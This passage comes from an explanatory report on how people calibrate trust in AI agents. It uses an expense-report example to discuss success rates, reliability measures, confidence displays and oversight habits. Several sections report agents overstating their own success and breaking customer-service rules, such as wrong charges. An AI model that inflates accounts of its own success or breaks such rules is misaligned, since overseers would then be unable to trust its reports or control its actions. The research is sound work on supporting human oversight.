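Better systems probably explain some of the change over time. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded. The staff also had four more months of practice, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from its users.

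The experiment with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence of habit. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other requests. The agent had not become safer in between. Some of the drop could be due to differences between testers who had short sessions and those who had long ones, but people in Kelley and colleagues' survey and Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews also described checking less as their trust grew.

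In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This is only weak evidence that they approve out of habit, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were bad and how many just weren't what the user wanted.

### What developers think they gain

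People don't necessarily learn from experience how much an agent helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
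| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were not bad at judging time in general. But a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and people can easily underestimate the time they spend prompting, waiting and reviewing.

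Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the main tool. AI didn't save these developers time, so they can't have kept using it because they learned that it did. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which could be a good reason to use it even if it is slower. The sample was small and the tools were far weaker than today's, so the lasting result is the gap between the developers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed, rather than the 19% slowdown.

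METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, began a follow-up study in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with AI slowing developers in either group by up to 9%. The real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI.

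Better tools are the most likely reason for the change among the original developers, but practice, different tasks and the loss of six participants could also have contributed. Developers who refuse to work without AI may do so because it helps them, because they mistakenly believe it does, or because they dislike the old way of working. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

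METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI as without it. Respondents estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, perhaps because AI leads people to do extra tasks that matter less. METR didn't time anyone's work, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains. So before Maria hands over more work because the agent seems to save time, she should time some reports with and without it.

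### Widening delegation in stages

Maria can gradually give the agent more freedom on one kind of report at a time. She should decide in advance what would make her reduce that freedom again, because people tend to change their estimates too little after each result.

| Stage | What the agent does | What Maria checks | Sign to widen | Sign to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Redoes old reports and submits nothing | Every report, against the audited version | Checked work costs less than work by hand | It costs more: keep doing these reports by hand |
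| Draft | Prepares new reports | Every report before it goes out | The estimated failure rate falls below the threshold in the checking rule | Checking and redoing cost more than work by hand |
| Submit | Submits ordinary reports itself | A random one in five, and anything unusual | The sample stays clean for several months | An error lifts the estimate above the threshold |
| Batch | Submits a month's reports together | A random sample before the batch goes out | None | Any serious error in the sample |

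For the €1,000 error and the full check, the threshold is a failure rate of 1.7%. If Maria started with no idea how often the agent fails, she would need 59 verified successes in a row to bring her estimate below that. An agent with a 95% success rate will rarely manage this, so it will usually stay at the draft stage, where it costs least. For the €50 error, two successes are enough to bring her estimate below 33%.

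A single failure after the 59 successes should raise the estimated failure rate to 3.2% and send the agent back to the draft stage, because 59 successes were only just enough to justify the extra freedom.

Checking one report in five reveals a decline slowly. If the provider replaces the model and the failure rate rises to 10%, Maria will go through an average of 56 reports, five or six of them wrong, before she catches an error in her sample. She should therefore return to the trial stage whenever she learns that the model has changed or a new kind of receipt appears, without waiting for a failure.

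She also needs to test her own checking. She can ask a colleague to put known errors into a few drafts and count how many she finds. At a 2% failure rate and a €1,000 loss, the €15 check is worth making only if it catches at least three-quarters of the errors. If she finds fewer, the agent's record is also less reliable than it looks, and she should improve the check before she delegates more to the agent.

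Some of this supervision can happen before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but did little monitoring while it worked. Software can also bring back human checks automatically. For example, Claude Code's automatic mode returns to asking for human approval after it has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Maria could similarly have the expense agent stop submitting reports after two are rejected in a week, until she has looked at the rejected ones.

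## Reporting success rates and their variation to users

Maria needed 59 verified successes before she could let the agent submit reports without a check. A vendor or an independent tester can run the same agent thousands of times, and she could start from their results. How much those results help her depends on what the tester measured, how closely the test resembles her work and whether she acts on the figures.

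### What Maria needs to know about a published rate

Suppose a tester has run the expense agent five times on each of 300 reports, and that it performs as it did in the earlier examples. A useful summary would contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task population | 300 random reports from last year at six companies: 80% card receipts only, 20% with handwritten foreign receipts |
| What counts as success | Right total, every cost in the right budget, nothing missing |
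| System tested | Model version, supporting software, settings and date |
| Runs | 5 per report, 1,500 in all |
| Mean success | 84% (95% on card receipts, 40% on handwritten ones) |
| 95% interval for the mean | 81% to 87% |
| Consistency over repeats | All five runs right on 62% of reports |
| Failures | 210 costs in the wrong budget, 30 wrong totals, no duplicate payments |

The last row matters a great deal for delegation. If a cost in the wrong budget loses €50 and a wrong total loses €1,000, an unchecked report loses €27 on average. Someone who assumed all 240 failures were as bad as a wrong total would estimate the loss at €160.

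Even a result of "no duplicate payments" leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit, so 1,500 clean runs on 300 reports suggest a rate below 0.2%. But if something unusual in a report triggers a duplicate payment, rerunning ordinary reports adds no evidence about how common such reports are. The number of trials is then 300, which only supports a rate below 1%.

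Readers can easily mistake a score for a success rate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on work that Epoch AI does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, the share of grading criteria their work met, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. A manager who took 65% for a success rate would expect about two out of three jobs to be usable as submitted, when none were.

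Hong and colleagues also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This keeps the test difficult, but the average leaves out some of the work AI can already do.

### Two agents with the same 80%

Suppose agent A succeeds every time on 80% of tasks and fails every time on the other 20%, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. A tester runs each agent five times on each of 200 tasks.

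| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Next run of a task succeeds, after one success on it | 100% | 80% |
| Next run of a task succeeds, after one failure on it | 0% | 80% |
| Margin of error for the mean (95%) | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |

Someone who needs the same job done every week should prefer A if A can do that job, which they can check with a single run. B would fail at the job about one week in five for as long as they used it.

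Someone who can recognise a good result at a glance should prefer B, because rerunning its failures until they succeed brings the average to just 1.25 attempts per task. With A, they would have to do a fifth of the tasks by hand, and could predict which ones only if the failures shared a visible feature.

The two agents are equally good for someone who gives an agent many different tasks, once each, and checks none of them. With either agent, the chance that five random tasks all go well is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Readers could mistake pass^5 for this chance, but it measures how often five attempts at the same task all succeed.

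### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures for the four parts of reliability described at the start: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Part | Measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | $(2p-1)^2$, averaged over tasks |
| | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
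| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and other resources vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats or tools |
| | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
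| | Discrimination | Chance that a success had higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

One study ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Consistency of outcomes was low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model knows more ways to attempt a task.

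Most models performed well despite failing tools and altered data formats, but some did clearly worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The most common rule violations in customer service were wrong charges and refunds. Recent models broke fewer rules overall.

Recent models also stated their confidence more accurately on average. But on the general-assistant tasks, they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. For example, if Agent A states 80% confidence after every task, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. If an agent instead stated 100% on the tasks it can do and 0% on the rest, Maria would know which results to check.

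The consistency scores are, if anything, too high, because they are based on only five runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 on outcomes, but its score from five runs would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail by chance. Agent B would average 0.49 instead of its true 0.36.

The customer-service results also rest on only 26 tasks. The original test had 50, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. With 26 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would produce a typical error of about 8 points in the mean of an agent like A. The safety scores also depend on the reliability of the language model that judged the rule violations.

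Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with more freedom should have to be more reliable. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

### Reliability profiles for a particular deployment

A test of a model can't cover everything about an agent built with it, because the company building the agent chooses its tools, its permissions and when a person must approve an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a standard document for each deployed agent. It contains a claim that the agent works reliably within four stated limits: how independently it acts, in what setting it works, which actions it may take and which controls contain it.

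For Maria's agent, the claim might cover expense reports under €2,000 from European staff. The agent may read receipts and fill in forms but not change anyone's bank details, and a person approves each submission. The proposal's five-step autonomy scale runs from read-only tools (T0) to agents that act without anyone's approval at the time (T4), and Maria's agent would be T2.

The evidence can have three levels. At the lowest, the company compiles its own documents. At the next, it tests the agent in the environment where it will work. At the highest, an independent assessor runs the same tests. Failing a minimum safety requirement blocks the profile even if average performance is high.

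A profile also expires after a set period or when something important changes, such as the model or the agent's permissions. Readers therefore don't have to work out for themselves whether it still applies, as they usually do with a published percentage.

The claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, a claim that people supervise the agent is false if the approval logs show that they accept everything by reflex. A company might fail this test if its staff behaved like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

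The proposal is a working draft, and its main readers would be banks, their suppliers and regulators. Someone in Maria's position would still want the success rates by type of report, because an agent can stay within every limit on its actions and still put a hotel bill in the wrong budget.

### Combining a published rate with five trials

Suppose an agent's published success rate is 80%, and Maria tries it on five different reports picked at random. She can use the published rate as the mean of her prior and apply the usual updating rule. She must also decide how many imagined trials the published rate should count as, which is harder.

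The number of published runs is a poor guide. Ten thousand runs would pin down the rate on the tester's tasks, but they wouldn't reduce the difference between those tasks and hers. What she needs is a guess at how far her own rate is likely to be from the published one. If $\mu$ is the published rate and $d$ is the typical gap, the weight of the prior is

$$S = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{d^2} - 1$$

| Typical gap | Weight of the published 80% | Estimate after 5 successes in 5 | Estimate after 2 successes in 5 |
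|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 63 trials | 81% | 77% |
| 10 points | 15 trials | 85% | 70% |
| 20 points | 3 trials | 93% | 55% |

A user who gets two successes in five trials should barely lower her confidence in the published success rate if the tester used expense reports much like hers. But if the test covered something else, her own five trials should count for more than all of the tester's.

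Gaps of 20 points in success rate are realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 on the same 500 software problems in two supporting programs, and it solved 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other. A rate published for one program would have been almost useless to someone using the other.

A model can lead on benchmarks and still do unacceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Tests on real work tend to be small, though. An earlier round of this test used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two unusual tasks could noticeably shift a model's score.

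Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

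The test itself may also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's reviewers recently examined eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. If Maria can't find out which tasks a percentage refers to, she should give it no more weight than a couple of trials.

All of this applies to trials on different reports. If she reruns a single report instead, the published consistency figures are more useful than the mean. When a task comes from the tested population and succeeds $k$ times in a row, the chance that the next run also succeeds is

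$$\frac{\text{pass\^{}}(k+1)}{\text{pass\^{}}k}$$

The expense agent has a 62.1% chance of succeeding on all of five runs of the same report (pass^5) and a 58.9% chance of succeeding on all of six (pass^6). If a user sees five successes on one report, the next run on that report therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding. She has almost certainly picked a report with only card receipts.

### Whether people use the figures they get

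*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no experiment had conclusively shown whether information about a model's performance helps people use it well, or which people it helps. Evidence since then is thin, and an earlier set of experiments remains among the most informative.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Vaughan and Wallach used the speed-dating task that Lu and Yin later adapted. Each of the 1,994 participants was told that a model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or was given no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, after 20 cases, a screen showed that the model had been right 80% of the time.

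Before that screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read nothing. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched before the screen, and 1.4% afterwards.

By the updating rule, the screen should have made little difference to people who believed the stated figure. The researchers had tested their models on 500 speed daters, and adding 16 successes in 20 trials to that record lowers 95% only to 94% and raises 60% only to 61%. People may have given too much weight to a small sample. But it was also reasonable to doubt that the stated figure applied, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get 16 or fewer right in only about 2% of samples of 20, and a model that is right 60% of the time would get 16 or more right in about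 5%.

Seeing a model perform poorly could cancel the effect of a high stated accuracy. In a second experiment, people saw that the model had been right only 55% of the time, and then relied on it about equally whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. In a third experiment, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy still affected reliance after people saw a 55% record. The observed record affected reliance whichever stated accuracy people had read.

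Disclosing a system's success rate can prevent serious harm when the system is bad. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of an old television show and guess which of three contestants was telling the truth about who they were. Participants then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The adviser was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, compared with 33% for random guessing.

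People who didn't know the 20% adviser's record followed it often enough to do worse than they had alone. When they knew its record, they relied on it less and no longer did worse. They also relied less on the 40% adviser once they knew its record. Disclosure changed little for the 60% adviser, and people did better with its help either way.

This test favoured disclosure because the researchers built each adviser's record from the transcripts that participants judged. The stated rate therefore fitted the task exactly, which a benchmark result rarely does.

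*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Its 377 participants each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their estimate. About half were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time and that this was better than most people. With every verdict, they also saw how often the AI was right about people over 21 (83%) and under 21 (70%).

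When asked at the end how accurate the AI had been, the informed group was off by an average of 14 percentage points and the uninformed group by 18. But the two groups revised their estimates in much the same way, and their final accuracy did not differ detectably. Overall, people's judgements were right 62% of the time before they saw the AI's verdict and 66% afterwards. The AI alone was right 76% of the time, so most of them would have done better by copying its verdict.

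According to the disclosed rates, an "over 21" verdict is 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21 as for someone under. By Bayes' rule, a participant who first put the chance that the person was over 21 at 45% should have raised it to about 69%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. Those who were nearly certain that the person was under 21 moved much too far, from an average of about 3% to 32%, when they should have moved to about 7%.

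These targets assume that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the person's. If both tend to misjudge the same photographs, people whose estimates were near the middle were right to move less. People who know they are often wrong when they feel sure have good reason to move further from an extreme estimate.

The three studies fit together if a figure changes people's behaviour mainly when it surprises them. In the photograph study, people with no information put the AI's accuracy at 67% on average. Figures near that level had little effect in any of the studies, while much higher or lower ones did:

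| Stated accuracy | Study | Reliance compared with no stated figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Lower |
| 60% | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Little change |
| 60% and 70% | Yin and colleagues | Little change |
| 76% | Kovach and colleagues | Little change |
| 90% and 95% | Yin and colleagues | Higher |

Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured what people expected of the AI, and attribute the excessive reliance on the worse advisers to overly high expectations. But the tasks were very different, and people may expect far more than 67% from a current agent. If so, reporting an accurate figure of 84% could now lower their reliance.

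All three studies also reported overall rates, or rates for two broad classes. An overall rate can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. In the earlier example, Maria knew the overall rate was 84% and still misjudged both kinds of report.

### Ways to show the numbers

The best-known experiments on formats for presenting probabilities come from outside AI. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems such as working out the chance of having a disease after a positive test. People gave the correct answer by Bayes' rule 16% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used counts of people.

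Counts would suit the expense agent too. Out of 100 reports, 80 have only card receipts and the agent gets 4 of those wrong, while 20 have handwritten receipts and it gets 12 of those wrong. A reader can quickly see that 12 of the 16 errors are in reports with handwritten receipts. Working this out from percentages (20% of reports have handwritten receipts, 40% of those are correct, and 84% of all reports are correct) takes some algebra.

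A dot plot shows a range of possible outcomes as a small number of equally likely ones. If Maria's office files 20 random reports a month, a plot of the errors in a month could have 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. Four of the dots would be at five errors or more. In 2018, Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested such plots with people deciding when to leave for a bus. Dot plots of possible arrival times improved their decisions, as did cumulative probability curves.

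An animated display shows one possible outcome after another, such as a month with three errors, then one with none, then one with five. In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar compared these animations with error bars and another static chart. People were much more accurate with the animations when comparing two or three uncertain quantities, but about as accurate with either format on most questions about a single quantity. Animation may therefore help users more when they are choosing between two agents than when they are reading a report on one.

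Intervals are compact, but readers can mistake what they cover. In 2020 Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman found that people overestimated the benefit of a treatment when a chart showed the uncertainty in the average instead of the spread of individual results. The expense agent's interval of 81% to 87% shows the uncertainty in its average success rate. In a month of 20 reports, the agent will usually get between 70% and 95% right. If Maria has seen only the narrower interval, she may take a month with six errors as proof that the agent has got worse.

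## Interface designs meant to correct trust, and how to test them

Maria can learn from a published success rate how often the expense agent fails, but not which of today's reports are wrong. An interface can give her more specific help while she works. Besides showing several outputs at once or presenting the agent as a black box, it can attach a confidence score to each report, word doubtful answers more cautiously, warn her about known weaknesses or keep a log of past results. Such a design helps her choose which reports to check only if it changes her trust in bad reports differently from her trust in good ones.

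### Learning to read a confidence score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how an AI system's confidence scores relate to its accuracy. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the verdict was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, so participants who always or never trusted it would also be right half the time.

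Each participant did 50 trials with one of four patterns of confidence:

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were always too high or too low. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts in the first ten trials but 19% in the last ten. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people never got above 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. On average, these people ended up ignoring the score instead of reading it backwards.

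Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If $c$ is the AI's confidence and $v$ is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's baseline trust and $w$ is how strongly they follow the score. A negative $w$ means that they read it backwards. After each trial, the person compares the outcome $g$ (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their estimate and adjusts both numbers:

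$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v) \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates, $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$, can differ between right and wrong verdicts. On average, people started with $b$ at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right. Suppose someone has these starting values and the average learning rates in the overconfident group. If the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong, their estimate for the next 90% score falls from 89% to 82%. The mistake also lowers their trust at other levels of confidence, and their estimate for a 50% score falls from 65% to 55%.

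In that group, baseline trust changed faster after wrong verdicts than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right ones (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal the AI's bias. The corresponding learning rates for $w$ are less certain because the overconfident AI's wrong verdicts came with scores near 50%, where the logarithm is close to zero and $w$ hardly changes at any learning rate.

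Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had earlier studied an AI whose confidence scores were misleading only briefly. Participants saw 60 answers to invented questions, judged whether each was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and gave lower confidence scores when it was wrong. After ten normal answers, one group saw five wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% or more. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal answers.

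In a follow-up, people who had seen five confident mistakes were still betting less after the 40th question than people who had seen none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). By then they judged 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92%, so they had almost fully recovered their ability to use the score but not their willingness to bet on it. Some caution was reasonable, because a system that has made five confident mistakes in a row may make more.

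Five right answers given with very low confidence also did harm. Dhuliawala and colleagues stress that they did less harm than confident mistakes, but the difference in later earnings was slight. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after the underconfident answers, 4.0 after confident mistakes, and 5.2 when they had seen neither.

### How much an agent's confidence can tell anyone

The dots experiment used unusually informative scores; someone who read them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Agents' estimates of their own success are far less informative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models review finished attempts at 100 difficult software tasks and estimate the chance that each attempt had succeeded. Each model reviewed work by an agent built on the same model. As before, a discrimination of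 0.5 means that the estimates don't distinguish successes from failures any better than chance.

| Model | Average estimate | Real success rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are out of date, but the difference between the two kinds of error still matters for design. With practice, Maria could learn to subtract 40 points from every score, as people did with the overconfident AI. But if good and bad reports get the same scores, practice can't help her tell them apart. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that agents' stated confidence exceeds their success rates, and recommends using that confidence only to rank outputs unless it has been recalibrated.

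Kaddour and colleagues then told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so they were lower overall but hardly better at distinguishing the two. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which would be an improvement, though chance could explain the difference.

Flagging or withholding answers based on even a fairly good score also catches many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system with a 25% error rate and a discrimination of 0.71, which it describes as typical of language models answering questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the system would also have to withhold 52% of its right ones. If Maria's interface flagged doubtful reports on that basis, she would spend much of her time checking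 good ones.

### Putting doubt into words

Many systems express doubt in words, which people find easier to read than numbers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" for one group, and with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" for another.

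People who saw no hedges answered 64% of the questions correctly. The figure was 73% with first-person hedges and 68% with impersonal ones, though the second improvement could be due to chance. People without any AI did best, at 74%. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows where the hedges helped:

| Hedge | People's accuracy when the AI was right (unhedged, then hedged) | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong (unhedged, then hedged) |
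|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92%, 89% | 44%, 52% |
| Impersonal | 95%, 83% | 33%, 48% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging seems to have helped by making people check the answers. After a first-person hedge, 34% said they had searched the internet themselves, compared with 23% after an unhedged answer.

This worked because the AI was wrong so often. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random first-person hedges would lower their accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, that point comes at about 57%. These thresholds are rough, but they suggest that an agent with an 84% success rate shouldn't hedge at random. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers,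 but no more accurate.

Hedges should be more useful if they reflect the model's actual uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their discrimination between right and wrong answers was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

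Steyvers and colleagues had other participants read explanations worded to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This selection simulates an interface that matches wording to confidence, but no participant used such an interface throughout.

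However, people's own answers did not improve, because they knew too little to find better answers when they doubted the model's. On questions where they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Maria can check the receipts, so a justified doubt should help her more.

Current models don't choose their hedges consistently enough to provide this. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedging phrase, they measured how often a model contradicted a statement it had hedged with that phrase when it answered the same question again. GPT-5's phrases predicted this rate with an average error of 11 percentage points within one set of questions, but the error rose to 26 points on a different set. So "probably"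 could mean something different in a budget forecast than in an expense report. The test also didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

Software can rewrite the hedges in a model's answer to match a separate measure of confidence, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes. The best measure tested came from running the prompt repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. The tests covered the models' wording, not how users respond to it.

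### Warning users about limits

An interface can also explain a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in Britain judged an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. Before they began, one group saw no examples, one saw predictions the AI was confident about, one saw predictions it was unsure about, and one saw both kinds. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

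The warning about altered pictures affected only people's ratings of individual predictions, and it did so inconsistently. It had no detectable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers allowed for earlier differences between participants. The examples made little difference, whether they showed the AI being confident or unsure.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust in the predictions and the AI's measured performance, while the introductions added about 3%. But much of the 31% could come from how the gap is calculated, because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone rated every prediction at 70%, people would count as well calibrated if their set was 70% accurate but not if it was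 50% accurate, even though nobody had noticed how accurate the AI was. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but they couldn't reliably model how it changed over the 15 cases. Participants never learned which predictions were right. In the dots experiment, people learned quickly when they were shown the right answer immediately, so missing feedback may explain the lack of learning better than the small number of cases does.

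### Outcome logs and practice trials

A log of results by type of task would show Maria where the agent's errors are concentrated. The closest evidence comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which tested descriptions of how a model performs on particular groups of cases. In studies with 225 people and three kinds of task, the descriptions helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

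Showing users a plain record of past performance has weaker support. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six decision aids in a task about meals for people with diabetes, with 18 people per aid. Showing confidence levels improved accuracy, but the gain from a chart of the AI's and the user's past performance could have been due to chance. Participants answered every question three times and saw the aid only on the third attempt, so part of any gain may come from reconsidering the question.

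Maria's log should separate reports she has checked from reports she has merely accepted, so that missed errors don't count as successes.

Practice trials with known answers would teach her faster than ordinary use. The interface could show her 20 old reports that an auditor has corrected, ask her how likely each is to be right, and then reveal the corrections. It would need to include more failures than usual, because 20 random card-receipt reports would contain only one failure on average. But if half of the practice reports are wrong, the interface must also show her the real failure rate, or she may expect the agent to fail half the time.

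Agents also need designs that deal with their actions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. They gave the agent wide freedom on advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to others. When it acted without showing them a preview, they tended to regret delegating even if they rated the result a success. The study didn't test whether previews helped them catch mistakes. Approval requests alone may not help much, since few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

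A more ambitious interface warns people only when they trust it too much or too little. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Over 15 sessions, correcting the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between the two estimates in all six cases where users trusted it too much. But one of the estimates relied on an observer's judgement, and the study had no comparison group.

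Most of these designs remain proposals as far as agents are concerned:

| Design | Tested on people with | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Simulated AI answers | Researchers have tested the scores, but not users' responses to them |
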